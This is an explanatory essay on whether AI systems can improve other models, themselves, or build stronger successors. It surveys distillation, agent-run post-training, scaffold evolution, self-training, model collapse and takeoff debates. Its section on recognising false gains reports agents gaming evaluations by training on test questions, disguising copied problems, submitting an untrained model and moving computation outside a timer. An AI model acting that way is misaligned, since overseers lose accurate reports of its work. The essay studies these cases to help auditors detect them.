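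A useful improver can be weaker than its target in almost every respect. A short program that compares a number with the correct answer can grade millions of attempts at problems it can't solve. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used similar checks to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, using tasks whose outcomes it could verify. The resulting model checked and reconsidered its own work, though its text was hard to read and mixed languages. In their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu find that improvement is strongest where the evaluator is most reliable, and they rank formal proof checkers as the most reliable and a model's unaided judgement of itself as the least.

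Another approach is to train a model specifically to improve other models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates post-training tasks an agent can run, then trains a model on records of the attempts. This is meant to put the skill in the model's weights, whereas other systems put it in the scaffold. A model trained this way could in principle be better at improving models than one that outperforms it on most other tasks.

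### Distillation, step by step

In distillation, the improver passes on its answers, or the probabilities behind them. One common form works as follows:

1. Choose a capable teacher and a student, usually a smaller model.
2. Give both the same passage. At each point, each model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word.
3. Calculate a loss, a number that grows as the student's probabilities differ more from the teacher's.
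4. Adjust the student's weights to reduce the loss, and leave the teacher unchanged.
5. Repeat over a large amount of text, then test the student on questions that were not in it.

If p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w and q(w) is the student's, the usual loss at one point in the text is

L = Σ p(w) × ln[p(w) / q(w)]

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Mathematicians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise.

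Suppose the passage is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. The loss is about 0.37. After some training, the student gives 80%, 15% and 5%, and the loss falls to about 0.04. Ordinary training would have used only the fact that the next word was Canberra. The teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is a more reasonable mistake than Melbourne, and that both are much better than "banana". Developers often flatten both sets of probabilities during training so that the small ones have more influence. They may also combine this loss with the ordinary loss on real text.

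Many developers can see only a rival's text, not its probabilities. They can still train the student to predict the teacher's answers word by word. Averaged over many answers, the loss for this training differs from the loss above only by an amount that the student cannot change, so both have the same optimum. The training signal is noisier, though, because each answer shows only the one word that the teacher produced at each point.

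Pure imitation usually keeps the student at or below the teacher's level because the formula doesn't include the correct answer. If the teacher gives Sydney 60%, the student that minimises the loss will also give Sydney 60%.

The developer can get around this by training the student only on answers that a checker has marked correct. Mistakes can also cancel out if they vary. If a teacher is right 70% of the time and otherwise gives a different wrong answer on each attempt, a student that learns these proportions and always gives its most probable answer could be right far more than 70% of the time. This won't help if the teacher repeats the same mistake. Reinforcement learning after imitation can improve the student further, and a student with more underlying ability than its teacher can sometimes surpass it, which matters when an AI helps build its successor.

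### When the teacher is too far ahead

Improving the teacher does not always improve the student, and can eventually make it worse, an effect called the "capacity gap". *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025), which tries to predict a student's error from its size, the teacher's size and the amount of text used to train each, reports this effect in experiments that held the student fixed and varied the teacher. A plausible reason is that a small student uses up its limited capacity on fine distinctions it can't reproduce, instead of simpler patterns it could have learned.

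*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposes that each size of student has one best size of teacher, which developers could calculate from small experiments. The calculation extrapolates from small models to large ones, so it is safer to train the student briefly with two or three teachers of different sizes and compare the results. A company whose newest model makes a poor teacher may do better with an older or smaller one.

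The size of the student matters too. To distil R1, the finished version of its reasoning model, DeepSeek fine-tuned existing open models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 samples generated with it. On AIME, the competition mathematics test, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives these scores for three of the students:

| Student's parameters | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| 7 billion | 55.5% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% |
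| 32 billion | 72.6% |

The first increase in size added 14 points and the second added only 3. Even a student model with 1.5 billion parameters scored higher on math tests than the models without reasoning training that DeepSeek used for comparison.

DeepSeek also trained smaller models directly with reinforcement learning, but distillation gave better results. This is probably because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does right some of the time, and a small model seldom produces a long, correct chain of reasoning by chance. The teacher's samples provide such chains from the start. However, the comparison leaves out the compute DeepSeek first used for large-scale reinforcement learning on the teacher, a much bigger model. Someone without a suitable teacher would have to count that compute as well.

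### A larger target

The base models in PostTrainBench are small, and each attempt takes little compute. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had agents post-train a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for Nvidia's public competition in logical reasoning puzzles. The work took several weeks on clusters of chips. People wrote and checked the initial training code, but the researchers report no human intervention after that until the final submission.

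In each of four rounds, eight agents worked separately. One repeated the baseline to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each explored a different change to the data or the training. A ninth agent then summarised the results, and a tenth rewrote the search plan for the next round. Each round started from the original code so that scores stayed comparable. Only the plan and a list of failed ideas carried over.

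| Round | Main approach | Internal score | Competition leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Human-written recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Adjust basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combine improvements, measure noise | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Raise the internal score | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Rebalance data for the competition | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, so the agents closed 86% of the gap. They ranked 8th of roughly 4,000 entries at the start of June 2026. These agents began from a working recipe, whereas the agents in PostTrainBench had to write everything themselves.

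In the third round, equation puzzles looked like the model's weakest area, and the agents raised its score on them from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The overall internal score rose by nine points, but the leaderboard score rose by only one. When the agents then gave equation puzzles less weight, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The next plan dropped the goal of raising internal scores and favoured changes that should carry over to the competition.

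Shi and colleagues regard this as evidence that the loop could make discoveries and revise its own rules of evidence. That seems too generous to me. The agents did have to find out when the internal score had become misleading, but people had already instructed the planning agent to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the difference between the two scores.

The final score might also be lower on a fresh set of puzzles, because the agents consulted the leaderboard after every round and it helped steer their search. The score comes from a single campaign, and the last two steps were one point each. Shi and colleagues don't name the model behind the agents, so we can't confirm that it was stronger than the model it was improving. They also ran the system on Nemotron models of 120 and 550 billion parameters, but there were no human results for comparison, so those runs show only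 that the process can finish at that scale.

The budget condition becomes much harder to meet as the target model grows. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, each experiment on a very small model lasts five minutes, so an agent can repeat any that look doubtful. Shi and colleagues estimate that a trial at 30 billion parameters costs very roughly a thousand times more, so their agents could not repeat each experiment until the noise averaged out.

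*RSI-Master* (2026) describes another system, which worked on a larger model with 35 billion parameters. On HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems, the system's model scored 4.00 and the official version scored zero. If the 4.00 is a percentage, it amounts to four or five problems. In a wider trial on specialised subjects, the system's model beat the base model in all 13 tests and the official version in seven.

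### Making the training code faster

An improver can also pass on its advantage as code. Whenever it releases a model, Anthropic gives it a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. According to the Claude 4 system card, this is a small language model that trains on ordinary processors (CPUs), without the specialised chips that large models need. The average speed-up rose quickly:

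| Model | Average speed-up |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2.99x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34x |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 51.91x |

Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. The result is useful for comparing models with humans and with each other, because they all started from the same code. But the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient that code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. The code for large models runs on different hardware, and specialists have already spent years optimising it, so there may be much less room for improvement.

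Large speed-up multiples also make the later time savings look bigger than they are. A threefold speed-up removes two thirds of the running time. Going from 3x to 52x removes most of the remaining third, which is valuable but less than the first threefold speed-up saved.

Faster code shortens training, but the small model becomes more capable only if someone uses the saved computing time for more data, a larger model or more experiments. The task also doesn't require a researcher's other skills. In the system card that reports the 52x result, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and it later reached the same judgement about Claude Opus 5.

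### Recognising a false gain

Training on the test is the most obvious way for an improver to raise a score without improving the model. Rank and colleagues had a language model inspect each run for cheating, and in one extended set of evaluations it flagged 23 cases across five agents. One agent, MiniMax M2.5, loaded all 448 questions of the science test, repeated them ten times in its training data, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit to the test. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer overall, was also flagged most often, 12 times in 84 runs. In one flagged run, it renamed the functions in copied coding problems but left their logic and test cases the same.

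A search for exact copies would miss that kind of disguise. It would also miss an agent that reads the test's marking criteria and writes training data to fit them, or one that downloads a public dataset containing test problems that someone else copied. An auditor therefore has to check where the training data came from and compare its items with the test in meaning as well as wording.

Another sign is a submitted model that doesn't match the training that supposedly produced it. After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of Qwen3-1.7B instead of a model it had trained, and disclosed this in a note in its code. Comparing the submitted weights with those of public models would expose a simple swap like this. Rerunning the training script from the original base model would too, but would take more compute.

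Rank and colleagues gave every flagged run the score of the untrained base model, so the known cases do not inflate the results. They acknowledge that their automated judge may miss some cases and wrongly flag other runs. This matters for the 89% function-calling result because the agent that achieved it, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, trained on that test's questions in runs with three of the four base models. The dataset's "train" section contained the evaluation questions, so the agent may have used them by mistake, but this would inflate its score as much as using them deliberately.

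Timing tests can go wrong in other ways. In some attempts at Anthropic's training-code task, Mythos Preview moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timer measured little more than a lookup. Anthropic excluded these attempts from the reported average. In a different optimisation job, the model ran about 160 further experiments, mostly on identical code, and recorded an unusually fast measurement as a new best. Comparing median times over repeated runs of the old and new versions would have shown that nothing had changed.

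The most general way to check an improvement is to test the model on questions that the stronger AI hasn't seen. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 post-train Qwen3-4B for 104 hours and try to raise its score on one group of tests. The researchers also score it on a second group that the agents never see. If the first score rises and the second doesn't, the agents have fitted the model to the tests they could see. For stronger evidence, someone outside the project can write new questions after the training ends and give them to the original model, the improved model and the official one under the same conditions.

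## Testing whether an AI can improve itself

When a stronger AI trains a weaker one, it passes on abilities it already has. An AI working on itself can't do that, so any improvement has to come from new information or from a way of telling its good attempts from its bad ones. The main thing to check is whether it has either. Before that, it helps to know which of four activities a claim describes, because they leave different things behind:

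| What the AI does | What changes | What stays fixed | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revises an answer | The text of the answer | Weights and scaffold | Until the task ends |
| Rewrites its scaffold | Prompts, tools, memory or program code | Weights | As long as the files remain |
| Trains on its own data | Weights | Usually the network's layout and the training rule | As long as the new weights are in use |
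| Modifies itself literally | The mechanism by which it thinks | Nothing, in principle | As long as the redesigned version runs |

Anyone with access to the system can tell the first three kinds of improvement apart by undoing them in turn. Starting a new conversation removes any gain from revised answers, and restoring the original scaffold removes any gain from scaffold changes. Any improvement that remains must be in the weights. Literal self-modification is harder to recognise because it also depends on how the AI chose the change.

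### Judging answers better than producing them

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. A checker then accepts 36 of the 40 right answers (90%) and 12 of the 60 wrong ones (20%). Of the 48 accepted answers, 75% are right, so the model can train on data that is better than its average output.

If the checker instead accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, it passes 20 right and 30 wrong. The accepted data is still 40% right, so the filtering has made the dataset smaller without making it more accurate.

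In general, if p is the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

share of accepted data that is right = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

This exceeds p whenever a is greater than b. The ratio a/b determines how much better the data gets. Here the model starts with two right answers for every three wrong ones. The checker multiplies those odds by 4.5, which gives three right answers for every wrong one.

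The checker's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this ratio. A checker that rejected all 100 answers would be correct on 60 of them but supply no training data.

Training on data that is 75% right also doesn't guarantee a model that is 75% right, since the accepted answers may come mostly from questions the model already found easy. If the model did reach 75% and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the next round's data would be 93% right. But the first round's data included 12 wrong answers that the checker had accepted, so the model may have learned to make the kinds of mistakes the checker misses. If the checker came to accept 90% of the remaining wrong answers, the ratio would fall to one and the data would stay 75% right.

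A model can sometimes check its own answers because judging an answer may be easier than producing one. For example, multiplying two numbers to confirm a factorisation takes far less work than finding the factors. But a model that doesn't know why an answer is wrong will often approve it. Chen, Wang and Qu cite work by Tan and colleagues on this problem. When a model's confidence helps set its reward, training over-rewards the mistakes the model is most confident about.

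The results on revising answers fit this condition. According to the same survey, Huang and colleagues found that models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make the answers worse. The Mirror Loop tested models from three companies on four kinds of task and found that the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% over ten rounds of self-criticism. It rose again after a single outside verification step in the third round.

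When revision helps, part of the benefit may come from more attempts. A fair comparison gives the model the same amount of computation to produce fresh answers without feedback. Chen, Wang and Qu also describe an analysis of 34 ways of using extra computation on answers, including self-revision and debate. The largest gain was 7.1 points, which required roughly 20 times the computation.

Some results appear to violate the condition. In one method the survey describes, a model improves at coding by training on its own samples, with no checker, teacher or reward. But the method restricts which words the model can choose when it samples, and this may act as a weak filter. If unlikely words are more often mistakes, removing them improves the data even though nobody has judged an answer. Voting among several answers can work in a similar way if mistakes vary more than correct answers. These methods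 help a model use what it already knows more consistently, so their gains should run out once the model usually gives its most probable answers.

### Rewriting the scaffold

The best-known experiment on scaffold rewriting is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a simple agent that could run commands and edit files. The model behind the agent stayed frozen. Each round went as follows:

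1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and if it can still edit code, it goes on to a larger set.
5. Agents that still work enter the archive, including ones that score worse than their parent.

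After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects), up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had found more precise ways to view and edit files. They had also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

The Polyglot run also shows that scores on the tasks used to guide a search can overstate improvement. On the 50 tasks that guided this search, the best agent scored 38%, up from 14%. The gain on the full benchmark was 16.5 points, almost a third less than the 24-point gain on those tasks. The run was also only partly self-improvement, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the modifications while OpenAI's o3-mini solved the test tasks.

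For recursion, the most important question is whether the later agents were better at improving agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a control in which the original agent made all the modifications. The control's early gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is good evidence that earlier changes helped the system make later ones, at least over 80 rounds. The control falls short of the swap test that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, in which the early and late improvers start from the same agent with the same budget. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume coding scores reflect the ability to self-modify.

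In a second control, each new agent built only on the latest working version. One bad modification then made later progress harder. The full system could return to an older branch, and its best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored below their own parents.

The improvements also worked with models that had played no part in the search. Replacing the original scaffold with the evolved one raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench from 19% to 59.5%, and o3-mini's from 23% to 33%. But the scaffold that evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score by only 4.5 points, so some of what these agents learned was specific to one kind of task.

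Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains, and they expect the frozen model to limit what the scaffold can achieve. The agent also had no control over the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

Later systems include some of these fixed parts in the self-improvement loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses agents by how productive their whole line of descendants is. This is closer to what recursion requires, since a mediocre coder may have better descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, the system with two modifiable agents, can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications and achieved gains in more than one domain. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Chen, Wang and Qu discuss, changes the evaluators along with the agents. That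 may keep the tests useful as the agents improve, but it makes progress harder to verify, because a rising score could mean that the evaluator has become more lenient.

Agents are also still poor at writing some parts of their scaffolds. The survey cites SkillsBench, which tests the written procedures that agents load as needed. Procedures written by people raised success rates by 16.2 points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain.

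### Training on one's own data

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model set coding problems for itself and then solve them. In one type of problem, the model writes a program and an input, Python runs the program to find the output, and the model then has to predict that output. In other problems, the model has to supply a missing input or program. Python checks the answers, and the training rewards the model for both setting and solving problems.

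The proposer gets no reward for a problem that the solver always fails or always solves. Otherwise, the reward is one minus the solver's success rate, so a problem solved in two of eight attempts gets 0.75, and one solved in six of eight gets 0.25. As the model improves, the reward for old problems falls, which encourages it to propose harder ones.

The method raised a coding model's average score by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. At 7 billion parameters, the average mathematics score rose by 15.2 points for the coding model and 10.9 for a general one, though both had trained only on coding problems. This makes it less likely that the models had only learned the quirks of their own exercises.

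"Zero data" is true only of this stage of training, because the models had already learned from vast amounts of human text. Python also supplied correct answers that didn't depend on the models' judgment. Zhao, Wu and colleagues say the cycle can repeat indefinitely. Larger models gained more, but this doesn't show that the hundredth round would be as productive as the first.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, which uses a different outside check. A model read a passage and wrote statements that followed from it. A copy of the model trained on those statements, then answered questions about the passage without seeing it. If the copy scored well, the original model learned to write more statements like those.

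Accuracy on the questions rose from 33.5% to 47%. Training the model on material it wrote itself worked better than training it on material written by GPT-4.1, a far larger model, perhaps because the reward measured how well this particular model learned from each text.

SEAL involves two levels of learning. A trial copy of the model learns the facts in one passage, while the original model learns how to write useful training material. The second kind of learning improves the model's ability to improve itself, though only narrowly.

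In a second experiment, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model with 1 billion parameters choose how to vary the examples in visual puzzles and how to train on them. They tested it five times on each of eight puzzles, which they had selected because the model could solve them with good settings. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts (29 of 40), compared with 20% before it had learned to make those choices, but the best human-designed settings still did better. The experiment shows that a model can learn to choose among tools people gave it, but it doesn't test whether the model could go beyond them.

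*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, explains that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the scaffold or how the model produces answers. In both SEAL and the follow-up, however, the model chooses only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then uses to produce new weights.

Other work from 2026 shows more clearly how self-training can fail. Chen, Wang and Qu report that Lin trained models on code with a reward based on verifiable results. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Two standard methods of limiting how far the weights drift did not prevent the collapse. A reliable checker is therefore necessary in most cases but not sufficient, because the training itself can become unstable. A separate study of self-play,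 in which a model sets its own problems, found that a system needs both a reward tied to something real and control over what enters its training data, and that it normally collapses if either fails.

The useful evidence that an AI keeps improving itself is its score after every round on tests that never influence the training. Comparing only the first and last versions can't show whether the gains were still growing, had stopped long before, or had begun to reverse.

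### Model collapse and the replies to it

Repeatedly training a model on its own output carries a further risk, called model collapse, even if most of that output is good. In a Nature paper that Chen, Wang and Qu discuss, Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained this way over successive generations lose the rare parts of their original data and eventually degenerate.

A model trained on another model's writing can lose rare facts. Suppose a fact appears in one of every thousand texts a model writes, and its successor trains on a thousand of those texts. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999 to the thousandth power, or about 37%. If those texts omit the fact and the successor has no other source for it, later generations can't recover it. Common facts almost always survive, so each generation may answer ordinary questions normally while its knowledge narrows.

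A checker only partly solves this, because it can remove wrong answers but can't restore correct ones that the model no longer produces. It may even speed up the narrowing if it accepts familiar kinds of answer more often than unfamiliar ones.

The main reply is that developers don't have to train on model output alone. They can keep the original human data, add new data, look things up, or reward variety. Chen, Wang and Qu cite experiments in which image-generating models trained successfully on their own images once researchers controlled for accumulated errors. They also cite Zenil, who argues that models degenerate if the share of information from outside the loop falls towards zero. That result is compatible with stable self-training as long as the share doesn't approach zero.

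Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) report in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that Dohmatob and colleagues showed that even a tiny fraction of synthetic data mixed into the training data can cause collapse, in the sense that enlarging the training set stops improving the model. This is a weaker kind of collapse than the one Shumailov and colleagues described, since a model that no longer benefits from more data may still work well. The result also doesn't settle what happens with carefully checked synthetic data. Absolute Zero adds the result of running Python to every problem, while text copied from an earlier model adds no new information about the world.

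Model collapse is therefore stronger evidence against a completely isolated loop than against self-improvement in general. How much outside information a loop needs is unknown and probably varies by task. Running code can be an easy way to check every attempt at a programming task, but when a model trains itself to give medical advice, it may take years to find out whether the advice was good.

### Is there an introspection threshold?

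Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose a different explanation for why self-improvement stalls. They argue that a system needs introspection, which they define as the ability to simulate its own operations and modify them accordingly. Self-improvement would be partial or would degrade below some threshold of this ability, and might sustain itself above it.

The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who noticed that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, whereas living things can produce offspring as complex as they are. He reasoned that a machine could do the same if it carried a description of itself. It would follow the description to build a copy of itself, and also duplicate the description and pass it on to the copy.

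A sentence can do something similar: Print the following twice, the second time in quotes: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotes:". Following the instruction reproduces the whole sentence. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, guarantees that programs can refer to their own code in this way. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use it to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result and writes a modified version.

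They then prove that such a structure is necessary if the system is finite, receives none of its own code from outside, works out its own edits, and can make any edit to any part of itself. A system that can make any edit can also make the empty edit, which means writing out its whole code unchanged. To do that, it needs a complete description of itself. A finite text can't contain a full literal copy of itself as one of its parts, so the system must store the description in another form and expand it.

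The argument holds as far as it goes, but its conclusion depends mostly on its assumptions. A system can improve a great deal without being able to change every part of itself. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its scores without changing its model.

The assumption that the system gets no code from outside is also stricter than most questions about AI require. An agent can usually open the file containing its own program. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang would say that such an agent still depends on external support, but for takeoff it makes little difference whether an AI reconstructs its code internally or reads it from a disk. If we count the disk as part of the system, an ordinary computer that stores a model's weights and the software to run them already has something close to the required structure, but it lacks information about which changes would help.

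According to a companion theorem, an introspective program can eventually modify itself into any other program. In the proof, the program counts through possible programs, from shorter to longer, until it has stored the target. This blind search could take longer than the age of the universe, so the theorem gives no reason to expect improvement at a useful speed.

A third theorem is that no general procedure can decide, for every possible modification, whether it is an improvement. Human engineers face the same limit, but they can still test particular changes.

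Zhang, Yuan and Zhang are careful to call the threshold a conjecture. They say that crossing it wouldn't guarantee better performance, and they don't claim to have proved that language models fall below it. Their case is weaker when they turn to experiments and suggest that loops stall because models lack a faithful model of themselves. In the Mirror Loop study, one outside check restarted progress without giving the models any new insight into how they work, which suggests a simpler cause, the lack of an outside check. To separate the two explanations, researchers could improve a system's information about itself while keeping the checker the same, and then do the reverse.

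### Yudkowsky and Hanson on a mind that rewrites itself

The strongest argument for a fast takeoff concerns literal self-modification. Yudkowsky set it out in 2008 in a debate with Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution designed the human brain, and the brain produces science and technology.
2. People have used their discoveries to make better tools and methods, but the brain itself has stayed much the same.
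3. An AI that could rewrite its own algorithm would remove this separation, because the thing doing the designing would also be the thing under design.
4. Each improvement would then immediately help to find the next one.
5. A process like this is unlikely to settle at a comfortable human pace, so it will probably either run out of improvements or accelerate sharply.

He also thought that discoveries differ greatly in size. Yampolskiy lists three terms that Yudkowsky used. A "cascade" is one development leading to another, a "cycle" is a cascade that repeats and benefits the original development, and an "insight" is new information that greatly increases the ability to optimise. An AI that found a few large insights about its own design might advance very far without many small steps.

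Hanson replied that feedback of this kind is ordinary. Companies use tools to make better tools, which in turn help improve the first ones. He asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that planned to keep a set of such tools to itself and improve them in secret until it could take over the world. He thought investors would be right to doubt the plan, because bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three such bursts in all of history that had substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

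His historical example was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who in the 1960s set out to build tools that would make his own team better at building tools. The work was influential, but the team didn't outgrow everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that the tools hadn't changed the team's brains, so the loop wasn't recursive enough to test his claim.

Hanson also thought that intelligence depends more on a large stock of knowledge than on a clever design. He expected many groups to build up that knowledge piece by piece and trade it, so a project working alone would find it hard to keep pace.

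Much of the dispute is about how many large improvements are available, and whether an AI can find them mainly by thinking or needs long experiments and knowledge held by others. Yudkowsky's fourth step can be true and still lead to little improvement. Yampolskiy describes a program that makes other programs faster and is then applied to itself. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes nothing is left to gain. The program does the same work faster, but it hasn't learned any new ways to speed up code.

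Language models partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. A fairly general learning method has produced a wide range of abilities, which fits Yudkowsky's view that a few ideas about design can matter a great deal. But the method needed enormous amounts of human writing and expensive training runs, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. No AI existed that could redesign itself directly, so neither fact shows what would happen if one did.

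### Lermen's point about insight

Yudkowsky's third step requires the AI to have permission to edit and to know what to change. Lermen thinks present systems lack that insight into what to change. He believes Yudkowsky expected AI to be at least somewhat interpretable from the start, but that AI developed differently.

Access to its own weights doesn't enable a model to identify which ones to change, just as having a brain doesn't enable a person to identify which connections to alter. Lermen expects automated research to get slower feedback than direct self-modification would, so Yudkowsky's argument for a very fast takeoff doesn't automatically apply to automated research.

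The evidence on models' self-knowledge is mixed. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on records of that behaviour. This suggests that models have access to some information about themselves that outsiders lack. Song and colleagues compared 21 models on their knowledge of language and found no such advantage. A similar model could predict a model's judgements about grammar as well as the model itself could. Even a model with a clear advantage in predicting its own answers would need much more self-knowledge to tell which of its weights to change.

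Lermen's argument is convincing about current systems but weaker as a prediction. An AI doesn't need special insight if ordinary research tools work on it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe work by Ferrando and colleagues, who found internal features that separate things a model knows about from things it doesn't. Changing those features altered how often the model made things up. People did that research from outside, and an AI with the same tools could try it on its own weights. It could also run many more trials than a human team, which might make up for some lack of understanding.

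### What would show literal self-modification

A model that changes its weights has not necessarily modified itself in Yudkowsky's sense. In SEAL, the model chooses its training data, but a standard training procedure determines how each weight changes. To modify itself in Yudkowsky's sense, an AI would have to identify a mechanism in its own thinking, design a change to it, and have some idea of what the change would do.

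Researchers could test whether an AI can improve itself by giving it a copy of itself and tools for inspecting and editing the copy's weights. Before each edit, the AI would record a specific prediction, for example that the copy will track 20 items instead of 10 and that its arithmetic will stay the same. The researchers would apply the edit without any further training and test the copy on new questions. They would also try random edits of the same size to learn how often a change helps by luck. If many candidate edits fail and the researchers report only the best one, the result is evidence that the AI found the edit by search, and little evidence that it understands how its weights work.

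Another model of similar ability should get the same tools and the same number of attempts. If it designs equally good edits, the first model has no special insight, though it may still be modifying itself successfully. If the first model does better, researchers would have to check that it hadn't simply seen more information about its own design.

Self-improvement is recursive only if the edited model is also better at making the next edit. Researchers could check this with a swap test between the original and edited models. Yudkowsky's argument would gain support if the edited model did better and the gains continued over several rounds, instead of fading as they do in Yampolskiy's illustration.

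The experiments on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Absolute Zero and SEAL don't attempt to have a model improve itself by inspecting and controlling its own weights. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find no established evidence that deployed language models can do this.

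## Testing whether an AI can build a stronger successor

An AI that builds a stronger successor has to produce abilities it lacks, and it isn't obvious that any machine can do this. Von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, treated the problem as one of complexity. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he described a "critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative", meaning that a machine below that size can build only machines simpler than itself. A machine above it can build others that are more complex and more capable than itself, if the process is "properly arranged".

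*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* makes the idea mathematically precise by ranking systems on their capacity to generate others. It proves that in most cases this rank falls irreversibly from parent to offspring. A system has to be above a threshold to avoid this decline.

To apply this to AI, let A be a system's ability at AI research. Let f(A) be the ability of the best system it can build with a given amount of data, computing power and time. There are three cases:

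- If f(A) is less than A, every successor is weaker than its builder, and a chain of successors gets steadily worse.
- If f(A) equals A, the system can at best match its own ability.
- If f(A) is greater than A, the system can build a stronger successor.

An invented formula shows how a small difference in starting ability can decide the outcome. Suppose that f(A) = A²/100:

| Starting ability | First successor | Second | Third |
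|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 64 | 41 | 17 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 110 | 121 | 146 | 214 |

The threshold in this example is 100. Nobody knows the real shape of f, and it changes with the resources available. The same AI might be below the threshold with one chip and above it with ten thousand, as Conitzer suggested about the system that trained his small language model.

The answer also depends on whether the builder is AI alone or people using AI. People already use AI models to build stronger ones, which is how each new generation is made. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic doesn't show whether AI could do this without people.

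### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2016), in *The Singularity*, an essay he first published in 2010, argued that a machine better than its human designers at designing machines must already be above the threshold. With H for the design ability of the humans, his reasoning is:

1. Humans build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, so A is greater than H.
2. A better designer can build better machines, so f(A) is greater than f(H).
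3. Humans built this machine, so it can't be better than the best machine they could build. A is therefore no greater than f(H).
4. So f(A) is greater than A, and the machine can build one better than itself.

The same reasoning applies to the next machine and every later one. The steps are valid, but they require H to cover everyone whose work went into the machine. A model that outperforms any single researcher may still be a worse designer than a company of a thousand people who draw on decades of published research. The second step also assumes that the machine has the same resources its builders had, and that a better designer always gets a better result from them.

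Even if all four steps hold, they establish only that each machine is better than the last, and the improvements could be tiny. Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that design ability grows in step with intelligence, is meant to rule this out.

How far a chain of AIs can improve depends heavily on whether the gain holds steady from one generation to the next. In one hypothetical chain, every generation is 10% more capable than its builder. In another, the gain starts at 10% and then halves each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on. Chalmers himself used this second pattern to illustrate how the thesis could fail.

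| Generation | Capability with constant 10% gains | Capability with halving gains |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 100 | about 13,800 | 1.21 |

In both chains, every AI builds a stronger successor (f(A) > A). Ten constant gains raise capability by 159%, while the halving gains raise it by at most about 21%, however many generations follow. So building a stronger successor doesn't show that an intelligence explosion has begun. Researchers would need to measure at least one more generation to see whether the gains are shrinking, which depends partly on the returns to research.

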